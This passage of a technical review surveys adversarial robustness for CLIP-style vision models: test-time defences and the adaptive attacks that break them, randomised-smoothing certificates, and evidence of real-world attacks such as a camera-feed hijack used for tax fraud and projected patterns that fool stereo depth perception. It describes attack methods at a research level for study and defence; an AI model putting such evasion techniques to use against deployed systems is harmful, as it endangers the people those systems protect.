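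Even the ranking of the defences can change between papers. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Backdoor as Probe defence, compared several methods on a more accurate CLIP. On five general datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Caltech-101), robust accuracy averaged 75.1% for R-TPT, 66.7% for the anti-adversary layer, 60.3% for Backdoor as Probe, 42.5% for ET3 and 31.2% for TTC. In Xing and colleagues' test at 1/255, TTC did better than the anti-adversary layer on the same datasets, averaging 44.8% against 19.8%. A ranking from any one of these papers is therefore weak evidence about which defence is best.

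### Computation for each image

Su and Balogh timed four systems on 1,000 images with one RTX A6000 graphics card. Undefended CLIP took 3.6 seconds, ATAC 18.4, TTC 20.7 and R-TPT 916. R-TPT took about 250 times as long as CLIP alone, and simple averaging over the copies would provide most of its gain.

Much of the difference comes from the number of passes through the encoder. ATAC needs six forward passes, one for the original image and five for its copies. ReACT-CLIP needs 14, including ten for the noisy copies. Neither needs a backward pass, whereas TTC needs one for every counterattack step.

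A drift gate adds one forward pass but can avoid many others by letting clean images skip the defence. In Malik, Naseer and Khan's tests, about 90% of clean images skipped it. If R-TPT ran only on the remaining 10%, the average clean image would take about 26 times as long as with undefended CLIP, instead of 250 times.

### Whether the attacker knows about the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights, its gradients and the class names, but doesn't know that a defence exists. Malik, Aremu and colleagues call this attacker "oblivious to the test-time defense", and Malik, Naseer and Khan make the same assumption.

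Both papers argue that it is realistic to assume an attacker who knows CLIP but not the defence. Anyone can download CLIP, but an outsider can't see what a company does to an image after receiving it. Earlier papers on TTC, R-TPT and AOM used the same assumption, so keeping it makes the results comparable. Malik, Aremu and colleagues add that the defender also lacks information, since their defence isn't given the attacker's budget. Malik, Naseer and Khan argue that the assumption suits their gate in particular, because the gate only detects attacks and leaves the image unchanged.

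The assumption fits someone who makes perturbed images with public CLIP and spreads them without a particular target in mind, but not an attacker who studies one system. The code for TTC and ReACT-CLIP is public, as CLIP is, so such an attacker could prepare for several likely defences at once. The argument about the gate is also weak. If a perturbation keeps the drift below the threshold, the system treats the image as clean and passes it to undefended CLIP, so an attacker can defeat the whole system by defeating the detector.

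Malik, Naseer and Khan computed their attacks on CLIP without the defence, and trying more kinds of attack doesn't fix that. They included a version of PGD that averages gradients over random changes, which is the usual way to attack a defence that uses randomness. The average of clean and robust accuracy for gated TTC fell only from 71.4% to 70.4%, but the attack didn't include the defence, so the averaging didn't cover the defence's randomness.

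The assumption also distorts comparisons with adversarial fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the weights of each fine-tuned model, but no access to the test-time defences. They therefore tested FARE on perturbations made for FARE, but TTC on perturbations made for undefended CLIP. In Schlarmann and colleagues' captioning tests, a LLaVA model with a FARE encoder lost almost no performance on perturbations made for the original CLIP. A fair comparison against an attacker unaware of the defences would test both on perturbations made for the original CLIP.

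The fine-tuned models in these comparisons were also weak. Xing and colleagues trained them on Tiny-ImageNet with two attack steps, and their best FARE model averaged 3.7% at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE, a larger model trained on ImageNet with ten attack steps, averaged 32.4% on a similar range of datasets. Su and Balogh followed the same general set-up and concluded that test-time defences are superior, but their table doesn't support that conclusion when the attacker knows about the defence.

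### Adaptive attacks

Xing and colleagues acknowledged that adaptive attacks can get round test-time defences, and described one against TTC without reporting results. Su and Balogh then tested two adaptive attacks against TTC and two against ATAC. Against ATAC, the "lure" attack triggers the correction and makes it produce a wrong answer, while the "avoid" attack is meant to keep the correction from starting. The attacks on TTC use similar ideas. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six datasets at 4/255.

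| Defence | PGD on undefended CLIP | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| ATAC | 76.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |

ATAC keeps more accuracy than TTC, but it loses about nine-tenths of its original score under the better attack. Su and Balogh describe what remains as nontrivial robustness. However, an attacker can try both attacks on every image, so accuracy against the two combined can't exceed 7.2%. Su and Balogh also count the longer attack time in ATAC's favour, but taking about 0.65 seconds per image instead of 0.15 is unlikely to deter an attacker.

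The avoid attack may be weaker than it could be. Su and Balogh explain that raising the loss for the correct class makes the drift vectors agree, which the attack is meant to prevent. Their adaptive tests raised this loss. Targeting a chosen wrong class instead might reduce the conflict, since that change alone cut ATAC's accuracy to 35.4%, even in an attack that did not account for the defence.

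*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks, and that their published results substantially overestimate their robustness. Each defence uses a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. Such a measurement distinguishes them only while attackers have no reason to alter it.

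The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (manipulating assumed difference), removes that separation. It produces adversarial images outside the range the defence is designed for, without computing its full gradient, and attackers can combine it with existing methods. It markedly reduced the robustness of various defences on 13 datasets. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the six defences, so ATAC may or may not have been one of them. ATAC does use a measurement of this kind, the agreement between its drift vectors.

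This result agrees with earlier tests of defences that run an optimisation for each image. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defences, and all of them lost accuracy. A detector based on CLIP's features gives the attacker another quantity to control, which the attacker can compute from the public weights. CLIP had seemed a more promising case because its features hold so much information about ordinary images.

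TTC, padding, drift gating and ReACT-CLIP all depend on a threshold for such a quantity. R-TPT treats every image the same way, so it needs no threshold and the argument against detectors doesn't apply to it directly. To defeat it, an attacker would need a perturbation that still works on most of the randomly altered copies, and could look for one by averaging gradients over many such copies. The comparisons by Li, Pang and colleagues and by Malik, Naseer and Khan don't include that attack, so R-TPT's scores of 35% and 62% were also measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

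## Proofs of robustness for an unmodified classifier

Randomised smoothing avoids the uncertainty of attack tests by providing a certificate, or proof of robustness, for each image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. It assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also applies to large pretrained networks.

### A vote over noisy copies

If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier $h$ returns the most common answer over noisy copies of the image:

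$$h(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

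$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ means that 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. In practice they set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of that length evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image can change each value by about 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file records. An attacker who changes only one value can change it by about 163/255.

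The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on $x$, which the attacker moves to $x+\delta$. The defender knows only that $f$ gives the top class on at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so the proof looks for the classifier that fits this fact and loses the most votes from the move. That classifier turns out to be linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the move, the top class keeps a share of at least

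$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. For any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares on noisy copies of the original image would change its majority vote.

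### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true share, using a method that gives too high a bound at most 0.1% of the time.
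4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 9,100 of 10,000 copies vote for "dog", for instance, the lower bound is about 0.90.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $N$ copies agree, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/N}$, where $\alpha=0.001$ is the allowed chance of error. The table applies the formula with $\sigma=0.5$.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
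|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

A classifier that gave the same answer to every possible image would be perfectly robust, but testing it on 100,000 noisy copies of an image could certify it only up to a radius of 1.91. A million copies would raise this limit to about 2.17. The limit rises in proportion to the noise, but more noise also makes the image harder to classify.

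### Putting a denoiser in front

The theorem applies to any classifier, but an ordinary one gets very small radii, or none, because it often misclassifies the noisy copies. These copies look very different from the clean photographs it was trained on. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of 194 on a 224 × 224 image, about 300 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on noisy images, which someone using a finished model may be unable to do.

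Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Smoothing*, kept the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before classification. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as $f$, so the same proof holds. Training the denoiser to make the classifier give the denoised copy the same label as the clean image works better than training it to restore the original pixels.

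Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4%. Adding the denoiser raised this to 33% when the denoiser was trained using the classifier's gradients and to 31% when it was trained without them. Cohen and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on noisy images, reached 49%.

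*Black-box Smoothing* also applies the method to image-classification services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks outsiders can only query. The tests used 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies can't certify a radius above $1.5\sigma$, and a larger radius would need many more queries per image.

### Two pretrained models and no new training

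Training a denoiser is unnecessary if a suitable one already exists. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser for BEiT, a pretrained vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, without training either model further.

As in DiffPure, the diffusion model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$ at noise level $t$. Smoothing adds noise without scaling the image. To match the two, Carlini and colleagues choose the level at which

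$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. On the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1, noise of 0.5 becomes 1, so $\alpha_t=0.5$.

Carlini and colleagues denoise each image in a single step, whereas DiffPure uses many. The single step takes far less computation, and BEiT classifies the resulting images more accurately. These images are blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while denoising in many steps can add sharp details that belong to another class.

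The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Each figure is the best over several noise levels. The last row shows the highest figure at each radius among the specially trained systems in Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (2019) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Custom denoiser, ordinary classifier | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
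| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best specially trained system | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

The two pretrained models do much better than specially trained systems at small radii, about as well at 1.5 and 2, and much worse at 3. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under very heavy noise the diffusion model starts to invent content.

No single system achieves all the results in the third row, because each noise level suits different radii. The next table shows the results for each noise level separately. Accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy without an attack.

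| Noise $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the number of samples. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which limits the radius they could certify to about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three noise levels. Some images may well be robust beyond those limits.

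Experiments on CIFAR-10 help to explain why diffusion models denoise so well. At a noise level of 0.5, a pretrained classifier was 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate when the denoiser was trained on the full range of levels. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 also depended on the classifier. It was 63.0% for a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset and 55.7% for a network trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning both on denoised images reduced the gap to less than two points. Broad pretraining apparently helps a classifier label images correctly despite the denoiser's errors.

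### Cost per certified prediction

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, using 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Predicting a class without certifying a radius requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system was 65% accurate and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The diffusion system is slower because every copy passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 chip, in batches of 32. At that speed, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is for each copy. The first is more plausible for a single pass through networks of this size. On CIFAR-10, their smaller models process 825 copies a second, so a certificate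 based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that the diffusion system took about 8.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing on ImageNet. The paper's own method, which uses the structure of a pretrained model's features, was 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based systems. It beat every other method in the comparison except those that use diffusion.

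Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with minimal loss. The loss depends on the radius a user needs. In the earlier example with 90% agreement, cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the radius only from 0.61 to 0.56, but cutting it to 100 lowers the radius to 0.38.

*RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of evaluations with one pass through a second network that predicts the radius. Its certified accuracy is close to that of the full procedure. But a predicted radius can be too large, so it counts as a certificate only if the prediction has a proven limit on its error. The method is most useful for certifying many images under the same classifier and noise, because the second network must be trained first.

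### Newer versions of diffusion smoothing

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced part of the lost accuracy to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is $\epsilon$ and the estimate is $\tilde\epsilon$, the denoised image is

$$\hat x=x+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon-\tilde\epsilon).$$

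The error grows with the noise level, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. To address this, they fine-tune the classifier on the worst cases. They start from random noise, change it with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the resulting image.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on 100 ImageNet images, with a smaller BEiT model than Carlini and colleagues used.

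| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on random denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on the worst cases | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Leaving the classifier unmodified therefore lowers the score by about 10 to 16 points at every radius in the table. The advantage of worst-case training over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain, because its one-point lead at a radius of 2 is a difference of a single image.

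*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) leaves both pretrained models unchanged. It denoises in several steps and mixes some of the original image back in at each one, with enough noise to preserve the proof. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the amount of noise vary between images. This could help because, in Carlini and colleagues' results, light noise is best for small radii and heavy noise is necessary for large ones. But an attacker might alter an image to change the amount of noise it gets, so the proof also has to cover how that amount is chosen.

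### Certificates for CLIP-style models

Once a user has fixed the class names, zero-shot CLIP is an ordinary classifier, so the same theorem applies. Changing the class names would normally require a new vote over thousands of noisy copies of each image. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) avoids most of this work by storing the image features of the noisy copies, which don't depend on the text, and comparing them with the sentences for the new class names.

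For CLIP ViT-B/32, 100,000 stored feature vectors take up about 200 megabytes per image. Sampling from a normal distribution fitted to the features saves space and is faster still. But in the paper's tests, the resulting radius was sometimes slightly larger than the one from real smoothing, so it isn't a valid certificate.

A certificate for the encoder itself could serve several tasks at once. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's unit-length features over noisy copies and prove a limit on how far an attacker can turn the average. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let $S=(1+c)/2$. Under a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to $\varepsilon$, the similarity between the attacked average and the clean features is at least

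$$2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

provided that this is positive. With $c=0.9$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the similarity can't fall below about 0.75.

Noise moves the features of an unprotected CLIP too far for this to give much protection. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoiser before the frozen encoder and a small network after it to correct the features. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a perturbation length of 0.25, the share of images that provably keep a similarity above 0.5 rose from 2.6% to 94.3% for CLIP and from 5.6% to 98.1% for SigLIP 2. At a length of 0.5, the shares with the added networks were 37.2% for CLIP and 56.4% for SigLIP 2.

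The limit on the features certifies a prediction if the classes are far enough apart. On a 50-class ImageNet task, using a classifier with a trained final layer, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 72.6% for CLIP and 81.3% for SigLIP 2. These figures aren't comparable with results on all 1,000 classes. Ordinary smoothing with the same added networks gave almost the same certified accuracy, 73.3% and 80.9%, so the main advantage of certifying features is that several tasks can share the result.

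Certificates are much weaker in zero-shot use. Xia and colleagues tested how well the encoders could find the right caption for a COCO photograph. At a radius of 0.25, the best certified accuracy was 16.8% for CLIP and 29.2% for SigLIP 2, compared with 56.1% and 67.7% on clean images without smoothing. Many captions describe similar scenes, so a small shift in the features can change which caption is closest.

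In the "dog" and "wolf" example for Nern and colleagues' bound, the answer is guaranteed only if the features move by less than about 0.11, so their cosine similarity with the clean features must stay above about 0.994. If noise alone lowers the average similarity to 0.9, this method can't certify the answer at any radius.

Models that generate text have no fixed list of classes to vote on. Seferis and colleagues use a second classifier to compare the outputs or sort them, for example into harmful and harmless. The guarantee applies to the category, not the exact words, and it depends on a limit on the second classifier's error rate.

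### What a certificate covers

These certificates cover perturbations measured by ℓ2 length, while most attacks on CLIP have an ℓ∞ budget. If an attacker can change each of $d$ pixel values by up to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation's ℓ2 length can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. On a 224 × 224 image, that is 1.52 for a budget of 1/255, 6.1 for 4/255 and 12.2 for 8/255.

A radius of 1.5 therefore almost covers the 1/255 attack that defeats undefended CLIP, and Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1% of ImageNet images at that radius. Covering 4/255 with 10,000 copies would require noise of at least 1.9, almost twice the full range of pixel values, even if the classifier gave every copy the same label. No result above comes close to the radius needed for 4/255. Like other norm-bounded results, these certificates do not cover stickers or crops.

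The certificate applies only to the smoothed system. If a company certifies its classifier by smoothing but answers users with a single pass through the original network, those users have no guarantee. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed system also has lower clean accuracy than BEiT alone, with 82.8% at the lightest noise level compared with 88.6% for BEiT.

A certificate proves only that an answer is stable. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a clean photograph of a wolf for a dog, it can still have a large certified radius around that wrong answer. High certified accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee a large radius for a new image, but the system can compute that image's radius when it arrives.

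Sampling also leaves a small chance of error. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical. It instead builds large networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change, so their certificates have no chance of error. This requires a purpose-built network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to keep CLIP.

An attacker can also stop the system from answering. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly shorter than the radius can bring the vote so close to even that a system voting over a limited number of copies abstains. Such a perturbation can't make the system give a wrong answer, except with the small probability allowed for sampling error, but abstaining may itself be harmful in some uses.

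### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

For a smoothed system, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from sampling error, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The gap between them can be large. With Xia and colleagues' added networks and $\sigma=0.5$, only 37.2% of images provably kept CLIP's features at a similarity above 0.5 under perturbations of length 0.5. A version of PGD from AutoAttack pushed no images below that similarity at a length of 1, and 58.2% stayed above it at a length of 4.

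Some of the gap arises because the proof has to hold for the least robust classifier that could have produced the same vote. The certified radius is exact for a linear classifier, but a neural network's decision boundary is rarely flat and at right angles to the attack. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they needed perturbations well beyond the certified radius to fool it on many images. The limited number of noisy copies also widens the gap by capping the radius that can be certified.

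The attack may also be too weak. Xia and colleagues report that their smoothed CLIP classifier was 86.8% accurate under attack with perturbations of length 0.5 and 86.2% accurate at length 16. Accuracy should fall more than that when the perturbation can be 32 times as large. The attack tried to move the features, not to change the class, so an attack on the class scores might do much better. At length 16, the same kind of attack left only 0.6% of images with a feature similarity above 0.5.

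They also put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Its captions were still correct for 63–71% of images, depending on the attack, compared with 1–3% for the original encoder and 18–44% for FARE. These attack tests don't prove robustness, because the system used only eight noisy copies and such perturbations can have a length of about 24, far beyond any certified radius. The attacks also kept their original settings, and averaging the gradient over many more noisy copies might lower the scores.

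Adversarially trained models often appear more robust than certified ones at the same budget. Huang and colleagues' best DINOv3 transformer was 55.8% accurate on ImageNet under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while Carlini and colleagues certified 29.5% accuracy at that radius. A stronger attack could lower the first figure but not the second, so the comparison doesn't establish which system is more robust. The adversarially trained model was also more accurate on clean images, 76.9% compared with 60.0%, and it needs one pass per image instead of thousands.

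## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers have fooled commercial vision systems with small computed perturbations, but evidence that anyone has done so for gain is much harder to find. Public knowledge of such attacks comes mainly from incident collections and surveys, which would normally miss an attack that its victim didn't notice.

### Incident collections

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched it for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. When they asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

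MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a more specialised collection called the *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), or ATLAS. It gives each attack technique a maturity label. "Realized" appears to mean that real attackers have used the technique, and "Demonstrated" that someone has shown it working, for example in an authorised mock attack. The table gives labels from the July 2026 version.

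| Technique | Label |
|---|---|
| Computing a perturbation with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Computing one by querying the model | Demonstrated |
| Computing one on a substitute model | Demonstrated |
| Interfering with the physical scene | Demonstrated |
| Changing the input by hand | Realized |
| Obtaining existing attack tools | Realized |

Computed perturbations, the main subject of laboratory work, have only the lower label. Obtaining attack tools has the higher label, but that entry also covers tools not designed to attack AI.

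These collections are small. ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020 when the security company Trend Micro contributed one in 2025. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. They found that published reports leave out so much about the company and its system that the attackers' motives often remain unclear. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that nobody had proposed a system for collecting AI security incidents, although regulation will require safety incidents to be collected.

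The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a company may mistake an attack for an ordinary error or see no benefit in disclosing it.

### Surveys of practitioners

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020) concluded from interviews with 28 organisations that practitioners lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems.

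For a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only three described evasion, meaning an input that misleads a trained model. One wrote about users spamming a system for job searches. The other two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Nine other replies were blank or too vague to classify.

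Only about 6% of the participants gave computer vision as their organisation's field, so these results are weak evidence about vision systems. The sample is also too small to rule out rare attacks. If 2% of organisations had experienced and noticed a computed perturbation, a random sample of 139 would have about a 6% chance of containing no cases.

To explain why they considered evasion irrelevant, eleven participants said that an attacker couldn't reach the system's inputs, ten pointed to their particular use of the model, and seven said they doubted that anyone had a motive.

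In a later study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about how much access outsiders have. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for attacks that don't need access to the model.

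The next table compares the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that attacks in 11 research papers needed. About 19% of practitioners did not answer.

| Queries | Practitioners allowing this number (%) | Papers needing this number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
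| Unlimited | 15.6 | – |

Most of the papers therefore studied a range in which few real systems set their limit, although the attacks would also work on systems with higher limits or none.

The 4.1% figure probably understates the risk to systems with public encoders. It counts cases in which outsiders can obtain the company's own model, but an attacker can sometimes succeed with the encoder alone. In the same survey, 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tuned models from third parties. That figure covers all kinds of models, so it doesn't show how many systems depend on CLIP or a similar encoder. Full fine-tuning can also make perturbations computed on the public encoder much less effective.

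### Face recognition and other image services

The clearest attack for profit on a vision system involved a tax authority that used face recognition to verify identity. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of an ATLAS record, the attackers used a virtual camera app to feed generated video to the service. They passed the identity check as their victim and sent fraudulent invoices through the tax system. MITRE (2023) put losses at more than $77 million in what is apparently the same case.

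MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, but the attackers replaced the whole camera feed instead of slightly changing an image. An encoder that resisted every perturbation within 4/255 could still have accepted the video because it showed a convincing face. Checking that the images came from a real camera would have addressed the problem more directly.

The closest matches to laboratory attacks come from red teams, groups authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* records that MITRE's red team made a commercial face identification service misidentify someone by changing the physical scene. An early list of ATLAS cases, *Case Studies Page*, describes a red team that queried a public version of a product's image model. The team built an automated system that kept altering an image until the model got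 it wrong. The changes were too faint for people to notice, and the altered image also fooled the product.

This second exercise shows how someone can use a public model to attack a private product, but the record doesn't indicate whether that model was a reused pretrained encoder. Shahgir and colleagues did use public encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, to attack commercial models, but those attacks were also researchers' tests.

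*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews ATLAS cases and prominent "real-world" attack papers with this distinction in mind. It argues that when academics attack a production system without malice, they show that the attack is possible but often leave it unclear who would want to carry it out. This is a fair objection to treating demonstrations as incidents, but it has less force for face recognition, where the tax fraud shows that a successful attack can pay well.

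### Driving

Researchers at the University of Florida recently demonstrated an attack on depth perception, which the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes. Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras placed side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, their focal length is $F$ pixels and the shift is $s$ pixels, the distance to the point is

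$$Z=\frac{FB}{s}.$$

A repeating pattern can make a stereo camera system match the wrong stripes. Suppose the focal length is $F=1{,}000$ pixels and the cameras are $B=0.2$ metres apart. A point 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the pattern repeats every 5 pixels and the system matches a stripe to its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 25 pixels and place the point 8 metres away.

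Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and all had the same weakness. Their work included simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site.

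Conventional algorithms have the same weakness, so clean training can't fully explain it. The pattern is visible, which puts it outside the small perturbation budgets used in tests of CLIP. The university's account doesn't identify any of the AI models as using a pretrained encoder.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, noted that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. An investigator who finds that a car braked for no apparent reason may therefore be unable to tell an attack from an accident. Two practitioners in the 2022 survey had the same problem with image-recognition errors. The accidental errors also give manufacturers a reason to fix the weakness even if nobody ever exploits it.

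### Content moderation, spam and phishing

People who post spam or run phishing sites have a motive to evade automated filters, and they can try again after each failure. The best-documented examples of evasion involve spam and phishing, not image moderation.

One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, and then share what they found. These users were attacking a deployed model by trial and error, without using gradients.

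Apruzzese and colleagues studied a cybersecurity company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that attackers have known for decades.

However, this sample could easily miss computed perturbations because it contained only pages close to the detector's decision boundary. A successful gradient attack can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. A page altered this way would have passed as harmless without reaching the experts.

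The same researchers described Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system doesn't return its result immediately, so an attacker gets little feedback. To succeed, a spammer has to get past every layer. Testing only the deep-learning models could therefore greatly overestimate how well an attack would work against the whole system.

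### Official guidance

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), the latest US guidance on these attacks, NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, and that stronger attacks have then broken them. It calls for future tests to use strong adaptive attacks. It describes adversarial training and two other approaches as the most promising directions, but does not go as far as recommending them for general use.

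NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box tests mainly as a way to find out what a worst-case attacker could do. It cites some papers that found models combining images and text somewhat resilient, and others that broke such models by attacking both inputs at once. It calls for more testing of these models.

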